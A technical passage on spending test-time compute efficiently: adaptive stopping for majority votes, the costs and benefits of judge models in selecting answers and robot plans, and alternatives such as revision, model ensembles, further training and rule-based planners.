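A program that votes can stop once the leading answer is unlikely to lose its lead. Komiyama and colleagues built such a rule for language models. After each new answer, the program calculates P, the probability that the current leader is also the model's most frequent answer in the long run. The calculation treats the true share of each answer as unknown and reserves a little probability for answers that haven't appeared yet. The program then computes

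s × P / (1 − P),

where s is the number of different answers so far, and stops when the result passes a threshold. This quantity approximates a Bayes factor, a measure of how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over another.

With these settings, three identical answers in a row give a value of about 89, while a three-to-two vote gives only about 4. At a threshold of 50, the program would stop after the three identical answers. If the answers kept splitting between two options, it might continue until one led by ten votes to three.

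On a set of 500 maths problems, the rule matched the accuracy of 10 fixed samples with an average of 3, and that of 100 with an average of about 10. It saved proportionally less generated text, because it stops early mainly on easy problems, where each answer is short. Komiyama and colleagues estimate that it reduces overall computing by a factor of two to five. Yano and colleagues' stopping rule for imperfect scorers saved a smaller share of samples.

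The voting rule finds the model's most common answer sooner, but it doesn't check whether that answer is right. If a planner's paths usually clip the same corner of a wall, three matching plans with that fault will end the search as quickly as three good ones. If the program grouped robot plans too loosely, it would also count different plans as matching and stop too soon.

### Paying for the judge

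In robot planning, scoring candidate plans often adds little computing time. SAGE, a method from Yuan Lu's team that scores the feasibility of each plan's opening steps, added 6.8% to the time per decision when it ranked 50 candidates. Its networks are small and process only ten transitions per plan, while the planner runs 20 denoising steps on each whole plan. The team also had to train two extra networks for 200,000 updates each, compared with a million for the planner.

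If sampling time grew in proportion to the number of plans, the same 6.8% increase would allow three or four more candidates. A better judge is a better use of that time here, because going from 50 candidates to 53 would hardly change the result, whereas SAGE raised the average benchmark score by 2.1 points.

Judging candidates can take more compute than generating them when the judge is a larger model. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Best-of-Evidence*, using questions about medical images. One model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a second model, which uses about seven times as much compute per word, checked them. Judging all 16 answers this way would take far more compute than writing them.

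The method checks individual claims that several answers share. If six of ten answers depend on the image being an X-ray, one check on that claim supports or undermines all six. It would also suit robot routes, where checking one doorway can rule out every plan that passes through it.

In an ideal case, checking individual claims takes far fewer checks than checking whole candidates. Suppose 64 candidates cover every combination of six yes-or-no claims, and exactly one combination is right. Six claim checks identify it, while checking whole candidates takes at least 60 checks to succeed 95% of the time. Real candidates rarely cover the combinations this evenly, and checking a claim that all the leading candidates share cannot change the choice between them.

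The program therefore ranks each possible check by

(expected best score after the check − best score now) / cost of the check.

Suppose answer A scores 0.6 and answer B scores 0.5. A check that takes 4 units of compute will change the scores to either 0.7 and 0.4 or 0.5 and 0.6, with equal probability. The check raises the expected best score from 0.6 to 0.65, a gain of 0.05, or 0.0125 per unit of compute. A check that would leave A ahead whatever the result usually has no value, even if it reveals something true.

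In practice, with a budget of 16 units per question, the method beat a plain majority vote by only 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points on four sets of questions, and two of the four gains were indistinguishable from zero. Zhang, Fang and colleagues measured how well each kind of check separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. When the larger model judged single claims from the whole image, the checks scored only 0.50 to 0.54, while judgments of whole answers scored 0.61 to 0.72. On one set of questions, running claim checks at random gave worse results than running none.

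On the hardest set, the majority vote was wrong on 1,333 questions, and checking could not have fixed 706 of them because none of the 16 answers was right. The experiment also used hand-assigned costs of 1, 4 or 8 units per check, so the results do not show how much time or money the method would save.

#### When the judge could do the job alone

A judge that can recognise a good answer may also be able to produce one. *Selecting or Solving?* (Meta, 2026) tested these two abilities separately. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, answered each multiple-choice question about a long video eight times. A second model then watched the video and either chose among the eight answers or answered the question without seeing them. The table gives accuracy in percent for Muse Spark 1.1, one of the two strongest judges.

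| Questions | Majority vote of eight | Muse chooses among the eight | Muse answers alone (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TempCompass | 79.2 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| Video-Holmes | 59.1 | 61.9 | 59.4 |
| MLVU-Test | 73.2 | 74.0 | 68.3 |
| VRBench | 91.0 | 87.8 | 84.1 |

On TempCompass, adding Muse as a judge gained eight points over the vote, but Muse alone did slightly better still, so the eight samples from the smaller model were wasted. On VRBench, adding a judge gave worse results than the vote alone. The judge's gain on MLVU-Test could be due to chance.

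Video-Holmes is the only set where choosing was clearly the best of the three in the table. The Meta team's largest gain there was 3.1 points, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, but it did not hold up in a stricter analysis that gave no credit for right answers outside the eight candidates and corrected for the number of tests.

Weak judges helped least. Phi-3.5, a small model, answered 32.5% of the Video-Holmes questions correctly alone and 51.8% when it chose among the eight answers. A simple vote among those answers was more accurate, at 58.9%, and needed no judge. Doubling the samples to 16 raised coverage from 78.8% to 82.5% but left the vote's accuracy at 59%.

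The team turns these results into a procedure that uses a small set of questions with known answers. It comes down to these decisions:

1. If the majority vote is already near its ceiling, which in their tests meant above about 87%, do not pay for a judge.
2. Otherwise, try a judge that is clearly stronger than the generator and comes from a different model family.
3. If the judge still doesn't beat the vote, use either the vote or the judge's own answers, whichever scored higher.

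TempCompass is a reason to always test the judge alone, even when it beats the vote. *Selecting or Solving?* counts passes through a model rather than tokens, so it doesn't show which option is most accurate for the same money.

### Spending the compute elsewhere

In an early comparison at matched compute, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues tested whether a small language model with extra compute at answer time could match a model about 14 times larger. It often could on easy and medium maths problems, especially if the model would answer few questions over its lifetime. The larger model did better on the hardest problems. This fits the coverage formula, since extra samples are nearly useless when p is close to zero, while a stronger model can raise p.

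They also compared independent samples with revision, in which the model writes a new attempt after seeing its earlier ones. Revision alone worked best on easy problems, while harder ones needed a mix of revisions and independent samples. This may be because revision is good at fixing small mistakes but poor at abandoning a wrong approach. Choosing the method by problem difficulty matched best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the compute.

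Revision and longer reasoning can delay a robot more than parallel sampling does, because their steps run in sequence. Eight attempts in parallel can finish in about the time of one, but eight in sequence take at least eight times as long. A warm start avoids most of this delay by running a few denoising steps on the old plan each time the robot moves, which spreads the revision over the episode.

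For planners that score candidates with a world model, combining several copies of the model can work better than drawing more samples. In the Push-T test by Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, combining three copies worked better than drawing three times as many samples with one copy, for the same number of model evaluations.

Training the generator to produce better plans takes a lot of compute once, then saves compute on every decision. In Cieślak and Łubiński's test with 3D-printed parts, 16 designs from the further-trained model gave better results than 64 from the original, a saving of 48 designs per request. If the training had used as much compute as generating a million designs, the savings would have matched it after about 21,000 requests. A closed-loop planner with the same saving at each step would reach that point in 21 runs of 1,000 steps. A planner used for a handful of unusual jobs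 might never reach it.

Where the rules of a task are known, writing them down can help more than extra samples or training. On the reactive traffic scenes where RAPiD's critic added about three points, the slower diffusion planner scored 82.80 alone and 92.90 with a rule-based refinement step. PDM-Closed, a planner made entirely of rules, scored 92.12. Reddy and colleagues do not report how long these two take, so the comparison isn't at equal compute. A car can also do well in many of the scenes by staying in its lane. PDM-Closed also beat RAPiD, 42 points to 30, on their second benchmark, which has construction zones, accidents and other unusual situations. But on the overtaking scenarios, which require driving in the oncoming lane, RAPiD scored 26 and PDM-Closed 9.
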